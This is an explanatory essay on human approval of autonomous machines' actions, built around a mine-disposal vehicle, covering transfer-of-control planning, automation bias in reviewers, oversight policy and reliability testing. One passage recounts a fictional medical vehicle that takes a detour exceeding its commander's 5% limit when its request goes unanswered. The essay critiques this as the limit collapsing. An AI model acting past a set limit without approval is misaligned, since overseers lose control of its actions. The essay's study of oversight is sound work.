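The researchers replaced the time limit with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of handing a decision over, gaining time and taking the decision back. They write H for giving the decision to the human, A for giving it to the software agent, and D for changing the team's arrangements to allow more time. Under the old rule, H(5)A, Friday asked the user, waited five minutes and then decided. Under a sequence such as HDHA, Friday asks the user, postpones the meeting, asks again, and only then decides.

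The best sequence depends on how good each party's decision would be, how likely the person is to answer by a given time, how quickly the harm from waiting grows, and how much harm comes from getting more time. Friday's new software used these factors to work out the best next step in each of 2,800 possible situations for a meeting, which differed in details such as the user's location and the time left. It penalised repeated postponements more heavily and effectively ruled out a fourth.

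The model's scores show why no single rule would work in every case. For a small meeting with the user in the office, asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277, deciding alone scored 14.8, and asking first but deciding alone if no answer came scored 41.9. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first and deciding alone both scored 14.6, since an answer would probably come too late to help.

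Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings moved or didn't take place, and Friday usually made at least half of these changes by itself. After the switch to the new method, the assistants never repeated the failures listed above. Their remaining mistakes were typically ones such as handing over a decision a few minutes too early. The researchers were among the users and didn't run the two versions side by side, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from planning sequences and how much from simply penalizing bad cancellations heavily.

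Most of the sequences that suited the office ended with Friday deciding. That is fine for a meeting but not for a step that a navy has reserved for a person. Users could also forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, and the software planned around the prohibition. A designer could use the same feature to stop the system from deciding on a detonation itself, and end the sequence with a safe action instead. The system would ask a person, delay, ask again, and withdraw if there was still no answer.

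### When to stop waiting

Suppose a disposal vehicle is next to a suspected mine and has asked for permission to fire. It has a 30% chance of getting an answer in each ten-minute period. If it leaves without one, it has to make a second trip, which carries a penalty of 40 units. The penalty for waiting is 2 units in the first period and doubles with each further period, as the battery runs down and the risk of discovery grows. Each extra period of waiting avoids an average of 0.3 × 40 = 12 penalty units, because an answer may make the second trip unnecessary.

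| Time already waited | Cost of waiting ten more minutes | Expected saving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 2 | 12 | Wait |
| 10 minutes | 4 | 12 | Wait |
| 20 minutes | 8 | 12 | Wait |
| 30 minutes | 16 | 12 | Leave |

The vehicle should leave after 30 minutes. The expected loss is then about 22, compared with 40 for leaving immediately and about 37 for waiting a full hour.

The limit exists because the cost of waiting accelerates. If every ten minutes cost 8, another ten minutes would always be worthwhile, however long the vehicle had already waited. Scerri and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general: if costs don't accelerate and the chance of an answer stays constant, a system that was right to ask should keep waiting. (A real vehicle would eventually run out of battery.)

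Gaining time can also help. Suppose that after 30 minutes the vehicle can move away and rest on the seabed, which adds a penalty of 5 units but resets the penalty for waiting to its starting level. Doing this once lowers the expected penalty of the whole plan to about 18.

Now suppose the vehicle can also fire without an answer. If there is a 2% chance that firing is a mistake, and a mistake counts as a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 20. That is less than the loss of 40 for a second trip, so a vehicle that only compared expected losses would wait 20 minutes and then fire. If a mistake counted as a loss of 5,000, the expected loss would be 100 and the vehicle would leave instead. The officer's authority would then depend on somebody's estimates of how likely a mistake is and how bad it would be, both of which are uncertain. If the navy has reserved the decision for a person, it is safer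 to remove the option of firing without an answer than to give it a high penalty.

### Answers that come too late

The vehicle also needs a rule for an approval that arrives after the situation has changed. In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) simulated two drones and a ground vehicle responding to an intruding drone on a coast. The system sends them out only if it has a threat confirmation and a human authorisation for the same target, both valid at the same moment. A confirmation lasts 10 seconds and an authorisation lasts 15. In the experiments, approvals delayed by up to 10 seconds worked, but those delayed by 20 seconds never did, because the threat confirmation had expired.

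*Faramesh* (2026) describes a control system for software agents that handles late answers by checking again. A person's approval updates the system's record of the situation, and the system then releases the action only if its rules permit it. Similarly, a disposal vehicle that receives approval after it has withdrawn should go back and look again before it fires.

### Approving in advance

If the officer won't be reachable during the mission, the navy can ask for a decision before it starts. This pre-authorisation covers objects that nobody has found yet, so the officer approves a class of objects within a set area and period.

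| | Approving one object | Approving a class |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Contact 14, from 10:05 to 10:15 | Any moored mine in the northern channel before 18:00 |
| What the officer can examine | Images of the object and its surroundings | The software's test results, charts and the expected traffic |
| Who decides that an object qualifies | The officer | The software |
| If a diver enters the water unexpectedly | The officer can refuse | The vehicle must detect the diver or receive a warning |
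| If the software keeps making the same mistake | The officer may notice it at the first object | The vehicle may repeat it until the permission ends |

With a class approval, the officer judges the software, the area and the likely conditions in advance, but no person judges whether to destroy a particular object when the system finds it. Someone looking at the picture might notice that the "mine" is one of a dozen identical fishing floats. Written conditions can exclude fishing floats, but only if someone thought of them beforehand.

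Small error rates also add up. Suppose the software is wrong about 2% of the objects it selects, and the vehicle destroys 40 of them under one permission. If the errors are independent, there is about a 55% chance of at least one wrong detonation. An officer who checked each object and caught 80% of the errors would reduce this to about 15%. But the errors may well be correlated, since the software could misidentify one type of float every time. A navy can limit the harm from repeated errors by allowing the vehicle only, say, three detonations before it has to report.

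Even permission for one target can allow more than the person expects. In the simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, launching a response doesn't use up the authorisation, so the system may issue the mission again while the authorisation remains valid and the sensors keep confirming the threat. There is little time for repeat missions in fifteen seconds, but there would be much more if the permission lasted all afternoon.

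### A threshold that triggers a report

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing "meaningful human control" with an approach in which a commander gives the machine a purpose and some limits, rather than a list of permitted targets. The idea comes from mission command, the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, but leaving them to work out how. The paper's main argument is that control conflicts with autonomy, because close human oversight limits the freedom that makes an autonomous machine useful. It adds that direct control slows decisions and relies on a communication link, which an enemy will attack. A machine that can act on its commander's intentions can continue without the link.

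In their fictional example, aircraft can't reach a badly wounded soldier, so the commander sends the soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The commander chooses a partly hidden route from the three the vehicle offers, and tells it to put concealment before speed, to report if it becomes more exposed, and to send a recommendation if changing route would add more than 5% to the travel time.

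Dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down. This adds 2–3% to the journey, and the vehicle only informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the way. The detour would add 7%, so the vehicle asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander hears partway through and approves the decision, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

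Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, and it was probably the right choice with a dying passenger. But the commander's order didn't specify what to do if a report failed to arrive. The vehicle's default was to proceed, so the 5% threshold stopped being a limit when the link failed. A commander who wanted a firm limit would have to add a second threshold that the vehicle may not cross without an answer, and accept that the soldier might die while the vehicle waited beside a fallen tree.

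The order also needs to define the 5% relative to the original plan. If the vehicle compared each detour with its latest estimate instead, it could make ten detours that each add 4% and take 48% longer without asking.

The proposal has not been tested in a trial, and the vehicle and events in the paper are invented. The paper acknowledges that engineers would still need a way to express a commander's intentions in a form that a machine can act on, and it describes shared understanding between people and machines as an unsolved research problem. The story also leaves out the hardest kind of decision, which is one that can't be reversed. The vehicle was still on the detour when the commander's approval arrived and could have turned back, but an officer who learns of a detonation afterwards can't undo it.

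## Do people who approve steps catch the machine's errors?

In experiments, people have caught between about a fifth and about four-fifths of a machine's mistakes. The share depends a lot on how often the machine is wrong and what else the reviewer has to do.

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of mistake that automation bias (over-reliance on a machine's output) can cause. A *commission error* is a wrong action taken because the machine recommended it, such as approving the destruction of a fishing float. An *omission error* is a failure to act because the machine gave no warning, such as sailing over a mine that the software never flagged. An approval step protects only against commission errors, because the vehicle requests approval only for objects it has flagged.

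*Complacency* means checking a machine too little, usually because it has worked well so far. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for people's attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and practice alone doesn't eliminate it.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a classic experiment in which participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while software monitored the engines. They noticed 33% of the software's failures when its reliability was constant, and 82% when it alternated between high and low. The problem largely disappeared when monitoring the engines was their only task. An officer who approves detonations between radio calls is in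 the same position as the participants who noticed 33%, because the officer has other work to do and the navy has tried hard to make the software consistent.

### What happens as the machine takes over more of the decision

A common prediction is that more automation will improve results while the machine works and make them worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The main support comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Three of the people who wrote the meta-analysis later defended it in Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

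Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the machine did more of the work within one of Parasuraman's four stages, from acquiring information to acting, or took over a later stage. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well two rankings agree. Here, a positive tau means that the measured outcome tended to rise with more automation.

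| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |

The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared software that only helped people analyse a situation with software that also helped them choose an action. The tau for normal running rose to 0.68, and the tau after a breakdown fell to −0.90. In mine hunting, the first kind of software marks likely mines on a chart, while the second proposes destroying one of them and waits for approval. A rule that an officer must approve each detonation allows either kind, but a navy that automates everything up to that approval is using the second.

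The −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group in Berlin.

"Breakdown" also meant that the automation stopped and a person had to take over by hand. An approving officer faces a different problem, because the software keeps working and gives no warning that its proposal is wrong. The meta-analysis counted following bad advice as a sign of lost situation awareness. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two.

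#### The argument over real control rooms

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) object that only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students. More automation improved routine performance in one of those four, worsened it in another and made no difference in two. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured what happened after a breakdown, and it found no effect. They conclude that the model may predict how students do on laboratory tasks they learned that day, but that designers of power stations shouldn't rely on it.

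The two had been running realistic simulator studies for years, and their talk *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) lists some going back to 1997. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they tested the lumberjack model with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out procedures with the help of software that was automated to varying degrees. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, although the model predicts that it falls. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures didn't appear.

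Wickens and colleagues reply that this wasn't a proper test, mainly because the fault was in a plant valve and the software never failed. Software that runs procedures reliably could well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, but that is little evidence of how the crew would cope if the software suggested a wrong step. The study also had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews in each condition, so it could have missed a real effect. Its awareness questionnaire asked which readings were important, and an experienced operator may know that without having noticed what the readings were. The operators also reported more trouble with being out of the loop as automation increased, which fits the model.

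Both sides have a point. A navy can't use the meta-analysis to predict how much worse its trained officers would do, or rely on the control-room study for reassurance about software that gives bad advice. Wickens and colleagues call the question open for real workplaces.

Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 article responded to the engineer David Kaber. He had acknowledged that experiments on levels of automation gave inconsistent results, but wanted to refine the levels and was reluctant to abandon them without a better replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that having no replacement is a poor reason to keep a model that predicts badly. In a later talk, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), Kaber still recommended levels for the early design of a system, but alongside several other methods, including studies of how people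 interact with prototypes.

Kaber also described how reviewers may get worse over time. Driver assistance handles the easy hazards, so drivers get less practice, and their skill at moderate hazards may fade before engineers can automate those too. There is some evidence of this in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors' detection rate fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. But if officers stop classifying sonar contacts themselves, a navy shouldn't assume they will stay good at judging the software's classifications.

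### Reviewing a wrong answer

Medical experiments come closer to the approving officer's situation, because researchers can plant wrong recommendations and count how many the participants accept. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each X-ray came with a rating supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers had deliberately made 12 of these ratings wrong.

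| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups score almost the same in the first column. An organisation that tested its reviewers only on correct recommendations would not learn that one group resisted bad advice more than twice as often as another. Even the most experienced radiologists correctly rated fewer than half of the images that came with bad advice, although they could see the images themselves. A wrong rating on this scale isn't always a missed cancer.

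Experiments from 2025 found the same weakness in people using language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

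This result is more worrying because all the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They also had 75 minutes for the six cases, or more than 12 minutes each, so extreme haste can't explain it.

Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Some participants had to correct any error they flagged, and this small extra task made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Paying for accuracy had no consistent effect. Attitude to AI was the best predictor of performance, with sceptical people catching more errors than people who liked AI. The stakes were low, but the navy should still expect more approvals if an officer can approve a detonation with one click and has to write a report to refuse one.

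Reviewers outside the laboratory may get far less than 12 minutes. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 cited intelligence officers who said that soldiers often took about 20 seconds to approve each bombing target from a list of people generated by a system called Lavender. According to the report, the soldiers mainly checked that the target was a man, although officers knew that the list was wrong in about 10% of cases. If the account is right, that check could catch an error only when the target was a woman. The Israeli military disputed the report and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 claims that they refused after software flagged them. Cigna disputed that report.

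#### Workload

In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) had pilots in a simulator watch a panel of lights and gauges and correct any that went wrong while a computer handled the targeting. The pilots responded to the panel faster when they had to confirm each target and fire the weapon themselves than when the computer did everything. Hancock had expected the opposite, that taking a decision away from busy pilots would free up their attention for other things.

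One possible reason is that the pilots under full automation still had to watch the targeting, even though they couldn't control it, since Hancock had told them he would ask how many targets the computer had hit correctly. The result suggests that keeping the final decision doesn't necessarily take much of a person's attention. It's less useful for estimating how well people catch errors, because the computer chose the wrong weapon only once in each automated trial, for the last of six targets, so the 12 pilots had only 12 chances between them to stop a wrong shot.

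### One wrong request in 201

Suppose that a vehicle makes 200 correct requests for every wrong one. An officer who examines a request properly takes two minutes, catches a wrong request 90% of the time, and mistakenly refuses 5% of the right ones. An officer who approves without looking takes five seconds and catches nothing. The table shows what happens over 201 requests as checking gives way to habit. (All the numbers are invented.)

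| Share of requests examined | Chance of catching the wrong one | Right requests refused | Time spent | Decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 10 | 6 h 42 min | 95.0% |
| Half | 45% | 5 | 3 h 29 min | 97.2% |
| One in ten | 9% | 1 | 55 min | 99.0% |
| None | 0% | 0 | 17 min | 99.5% |

The figures in the last column improve as the officer gets worse. An officer who approves everything makes the correct decision 200 times out of 201 and finishes in 17 minutes. The conscientious officer is slower, holds up ten legitimate detonations and scores lower. Whether those ten refusals are justified depends on the expected losses, and they probably are when a diver's life is at risk. But a supervisor who tracks only speed and agreement with the software will reward the officer who approves everything.

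The officer's own experience also discourages checking. Only about one in twelve of the careful officer's refusals is right, so colleagues will keep pointing out that the object really was a mine. An officer whose checking has slipped to one request in ten will properly examine a wrong one only about once in 2,000 requests. At 20 requests a day, that is about once every 100 days, so the officer will rarely see a reason to check.

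The 90% is also optimistic, because people miss more of what they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a little like screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The vehicle's errors in the example are rarer still, at 0.5%.

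As the machine improves, its reviewer therefore catches a smaller share of its errors. If engineers cut the error rate from 1 in 201 to 1 in 2,001, the officer will see even fewer mistakes and have less reason to examine each request. Wrong detonations will probably still fall, but by less than the navy would predict if it multiplied the new error rate by the old catch rate.

Reviewers can also do harm by overruling a machine that is right. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform people alone where people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. Most of the experiments measured overall performance, though, so they don't show whether approval reduces the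 expected loss from a dangerous action.

### Does requiring approval excuse bad machines?

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green argues that rules requiring human review do more harm than good because the review is weak. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for some human role in decisions governments make with the help of software. He first argues, from evidence like that above, that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them.

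He then argues that, as a result, an agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can point to the official who signs off each decision, and critics who would have opposed the algorithm may accept it. The rule gives a false sense of security. It also makes the official a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for errors that the agency and its supplier built in.

Suppose a navy will accept no more than one wrong detonation per 2,000 requests. The vehicle in the example is wrong once in 201, about ten times too often. If the navy assumes that an officer will catch 90% of these errors, it expects one wrong detonation in 2,010 requests and accepts the vehicle. If the officer actually catches 9%, the rate is one in 221. The navy has then relied on a safeguard that barely works to accept a vehicle it would otherwise have rejected.

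A defender of approval could argue that an officer who catches 9% of errors is better than nobody, which is true if the navy would have used the vehicle anyway. But if the vehicle was approved only because an officer was promised, then without the requirement there would have been no vehicle and no wrong detonations. The disagreement therefore depends partly on what the agency would have done without the rule. Green thinks oversight rules often determine whether an agency adopts a system, but this is hard to prove because nobody can observe the same agency deciding both with and without the rule.

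The best answer to Green is to accept his evidence and change the rule. The rule could require an agency to say first whether the machine would be acceptable without a reviewer. If it would, the reviewer is an extra protection and can't be an excuse. If it wouldn't, the agency would have to measure how many errors its reviewers catch under working conditions and show that they catch enough to make the machine acceptable. Green proposes something similar. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and submit both for public review before adopting it.

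Few rules require evidence that the people who approve steps catch the machine's errors. The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch. A navy would also have difficulty publishing test results, because they could show an enemy which decoys its officers approve as targets.

Accountability and the view that some decisions belong to people are also reasons to require human approval, and they don't depend only on how many errors reviewers catch. But they do depend on the reviewer paying attention, because an officer who approves a step in five seconds hasn't made much of a decision.

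### Remedies that researchers have tested

#### Sending fewer requests

Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, studied how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to automatic reminders and warnings. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received during the same patient visit, and they were also less likely to accept one when more of the reminders were repeats. The researchers found no effect of workload itself, and no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to a newly introduced alert.

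This supports cutting repeated requests, but only indirectly, because the clinicians were ignoring advice to act, whereas a careless officer follows the advice. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to get fewer alerts. A navy that cuts the number of requests also has to let the machine make the decisions it no longer sends for approval, or approve them in advance, and no reviewer will see the errors in those decisions.

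#### Making the reviewer judge first

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in which people judged defendants in simulated criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when participants saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested, with 199 participants, several ways to make people think before accepting an AI system's suggestion, such as having them decide first or wait for the answer. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding explanations did, but didn't eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so officers might ask for such a design to be removed even if it works.

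For mine disposal, this would mean showing the officer the sonar and camera images without the software's label, asking what the object is, and revealing the label only after the officer has answered. The images still come from the vehicle, which may have pointed its camera at the wrong object, so judging first doesn't make the evidence fully independent. Images from a second vehicle would be better.

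#### Adding a second reviewer

In the best-known test, adding a second person did not help catch the automation's errors. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated cockpit. The crews were as likely as people working alone to miss a problem that the automation hadn't announced, and to follow a wrong instruction that other instruments contradicted.

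The crew members worked together and saw the same displays. Two officers who judge separately from different evidence, as the EU's rule on matching faces requires, might do better, but this experiment didn't test that. It did find that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Commission errors are the ones that matter for an approval step, so the training may be worth having, although the AI-trained doctors in the 2025 experiment show that it doesn't always prevent them.

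#### Planting errors

Airports already insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that their screeners see, which keeps screeners alert and shows managers who is missing things. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments in which people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback.

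In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 participants to run a simulated process plant with an automated assistant, and exposed some of them to wrong diagnoses during the training. Those participants later checked more of the evidence behind the assistant's recommendations, but not all of it. Some of the 24 followed a wrong diagnosis when the assistant later gave one.

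Planting errors also lets a navy measure the catch rate, which Green's critics and supporters both need. At a rate of one real error in 201 requests, a navy would have to wait for about 4,000 requests to see how an officer handles 20 errors, and it might never find out about some of them. It can plant 20 in a month. The estimate would still be rough, because an officer who catches 15 out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

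The planted cases have to resemble the machine's real mistakes, or officers will learn to spot the test. They also have to be harmless, so a filter has to stop the vehicle from firing if an officer approves a planted request. A faulty filter could let that approval through or block the approval of a real request. Planting errors during exercises with dummy charges is safer, but officers who know they are in an exercise may be more careful than usual.

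#### Showing the whole crew what is missing

The Authority Pathway, from the government agency Defence Research and Development Canada, grew out of trials in which a crew of six operated a simulated armed drone. Several crew members lost track of the situation, and they didn't consider the rules of engagement or the laws of war while attacking targets. Participants said an automated aid could help.

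The resulting display shows the steps needed before an attack, with finished steps in green and unfinished ones in orange. The crew completes a checklist to confirm the target's identity, and its commander asks a higher authority for permission to use force. The crew then estimates the harm to civilians and plans the attack, and the commander makes a second request, for permission to release the weapon. The person deciding on a request can see the checklists and send the request back with the incomplete items marked.

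This design gives the approver more than a yes-or-no question, and it separates identifying the target from attacking it. Its weak point is that a ticked box doesn't prove the item was checked correctly. If the crew has misidentified a building, the authority still receives a complete green checklist for it. The designers themselves warned that, because of automation bias, a crew used to the system's cues may hesitate to report something when no cue appears.

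When the designers described the system in 2017, they expected the shared display to improve the crew's awareness, but they left testing this to a future trial. A crew can follow every step correctly and still attack the wrong target, so a useful trial would have to deliberately include wrong targets with complete checklists and count how many the authority refused.

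## What evidence would justify letting the machine take a reserved step alone?

A navy considering dropping the officer's approval should compare the vehicle acting alone with the vehicle and its officer together, under the conditions in which it would use them. Showing that the vehicle performs better than an unaided person isn't enough.

Suppose, using invented figures, that out of 1,000 decisions to fire, an unaided officer gets 40 wrong and the vehicle gets 20 wrong. If an officer who reviews the vehicle's requests catches 80% of its errors, the two together get 4 wrong, so removing the officer would multiply the wrong detonations by five. If the officer catches 9%, the two together get about 18 wrong, so removing the officer would add only about 2 errors. The navy therefore has to measure its officers' catch rate before it can decide whether to let the vehicle fire alone.

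Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the much smaller set of results that also covered AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Whether combining them helps may depend on which performs better alone, as it did in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues.

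Human performance may also be improvable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies in the 2024 review and found that most overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants how their decisions turned out. It found tentative evidence of better results in studies that gave this feedback. A navy should therefore tell its officers what the objects they ruled on turned out to be before it concludes that the officers add nothing.

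To compare the vehicle's decisions with the officer's, the navy can record, before the officer answers, what the vehicle would have done. It also has to find out which decision was right. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain why this is difficult with self-driving cars. If a safety monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. In mine hunting, someone has to go back and examine the objects that the officer refused to destroy.

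### How many trials a claim needs

If a machine fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, or about 3/*n*. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The number rises to about 4,700 if the machine fails once, and to about 6,300 if it fails twice.

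The machine's true failure rate has to be much lower than the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. With a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000, it would complete 3,000 trials without a failure only 37% of the time.

Each trial must also give the machine a chance to make the error being measured. A test with 3,000 real mines would not measure how often the vehicle blows up fishing floats. Salako and Muhammad find that records which count failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

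When engineers fix a fault after a failure, it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025). Engineers will want to restart the count from zero instead. If the failure came on the 500th trial, restarting would require 3,000 more clean trials, while keeping the count would require about 4,200 more. A team that can restart as often as it likes will also eventually get a clean run by luck, even if its fixes achieve nothing.

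Good evidence from before the trials can reduce the number needed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start with an assessor who has confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than the engineers' goal, *ε*. The assessor wants to show that it is below a looser limit, *b*. In the worst case that fits this belief, the machine either only just meets the goal or only just misses the limit. After *n* clean trials, the assessor's confidence that it meets the limit is then at least:

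*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

The table applies this formula to a limit of 1 in 1,000, with a goal of 1 in 10,000.

| Confidence before the trials that the machine meets the goal | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The 90% in the first row has to rest on solid evidence, such as a simple, thoroughly checked safety system or the record of similar machines. A team that merely feels 90% sure has no good reason to skip more than 2,000 trials.

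### Why a clean record can mislead

Trials are rarely independent. Suppose a vehicle approaches 60 dummy objects 50 times each, and its software always classifies a given object the same way. The navy has recorded 3,000 trials, but only 60 are independent, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 5% rather than 0.1%.

Failures also tend to cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a self-driving car that meets a sudden change in conditions and makes several mistakes in a row. They also show that a long run without failures can justify less confidence than one with a few failures. A perfect record might mean that the machine is reliable, or that the trials were so alike that they would pass or fail together. A few isolated failures among many successes make the second explanation less likely.

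A new seabed also weakens the result. Zhao and colleagues consider a similar case, a self-driving car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatal accident. Given strong initial confidence in the design, that is enough to show that the car is as safe there as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is only 99% confident of this, the car needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles for the first city because the strong initial confidence applied only there.

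The same calculation applies to each new version of the software. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) advises retesting after every change to the data, algorithm or hardware. At 20 objects a day, 3,000 trials take 150 days, so a team that updates its software every month would replace each version before it finished testing it.

Testing alone can't practically demonstrate very low failure rates. Showing a rate below one in a million would take three million trials without a failure, or about 410 years at 20 a day. Operational use would produce data faster, but Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, point out that this means fielding an unverified system for a long time. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which only deployment can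 resolve the uncertainty, but the uncertainty is too great to justify deployment on the basis of high confidence. It proposes combining testing with rigorous engineering, feedback after deployment and a good safety culture.

### Evidence besides trials

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, divide a system's behaviour into three layers, because different kinds of evidence suit each one:

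- Reactions are low-level control, such as holding position beside a mine in a current.
- Rules are explicit requirements, such as not firing if a boat is within 600 metres.
- Principles guide the system when the rules don't fit, for example if a mine breaks loose and drifts towards a ferry.

Mathematical proof suits the rules best. For example, model checking can show that the decision software never chooses to fire when it has registered a boat as too close. Reactions depend on water, motors and sensors, so engineers mostly have to prove properties of simplified models and test the real vehicle. Runtime verification instead checks the system against its requirements while it operates. Fisher and colleagues consider it unsuitable for requirements that the system must never violate, because it may detect a violation only once it has happened. It could usefully warn that the battery is running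 low, but it might not detect a wrongful detonation in time to prevent it.

To decide what to require, they suggest looking at how people qualify for the same job, including abilities that no examiner tests. A pilot would notice if a wing came off, but software has to be designed to detect it. A navy may examine an officer's knowledge of explosives without testing whether the officer would react to people waving from a boat.

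Limiting where and when the machine may act alone reduces the evidence needed. Car engineers call these limits the operational design domain. A navy that allowed a vehicle to fire alone only over flat sand, in weak currents and in a closed area would need evidence only for those conditions. But the vehicle must be able to recognise when it has left them, which Leahy and colleagues regard as an unsolved problem for systems in complex environments.

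A safety case brings the evidence together in a structured argument. The main claim might be that, within its limits, the vehicle wrongly destroys fewer than one object in 1,000. The supporting evidence would be the trial results, the proof about the decision software, tests of how well the sensors detect boats, and records showing that the installed software is the version that passed. Dstl also recommends looking for evidence against the claim, and suspects that a team that finds none hasn't looked hard enough.

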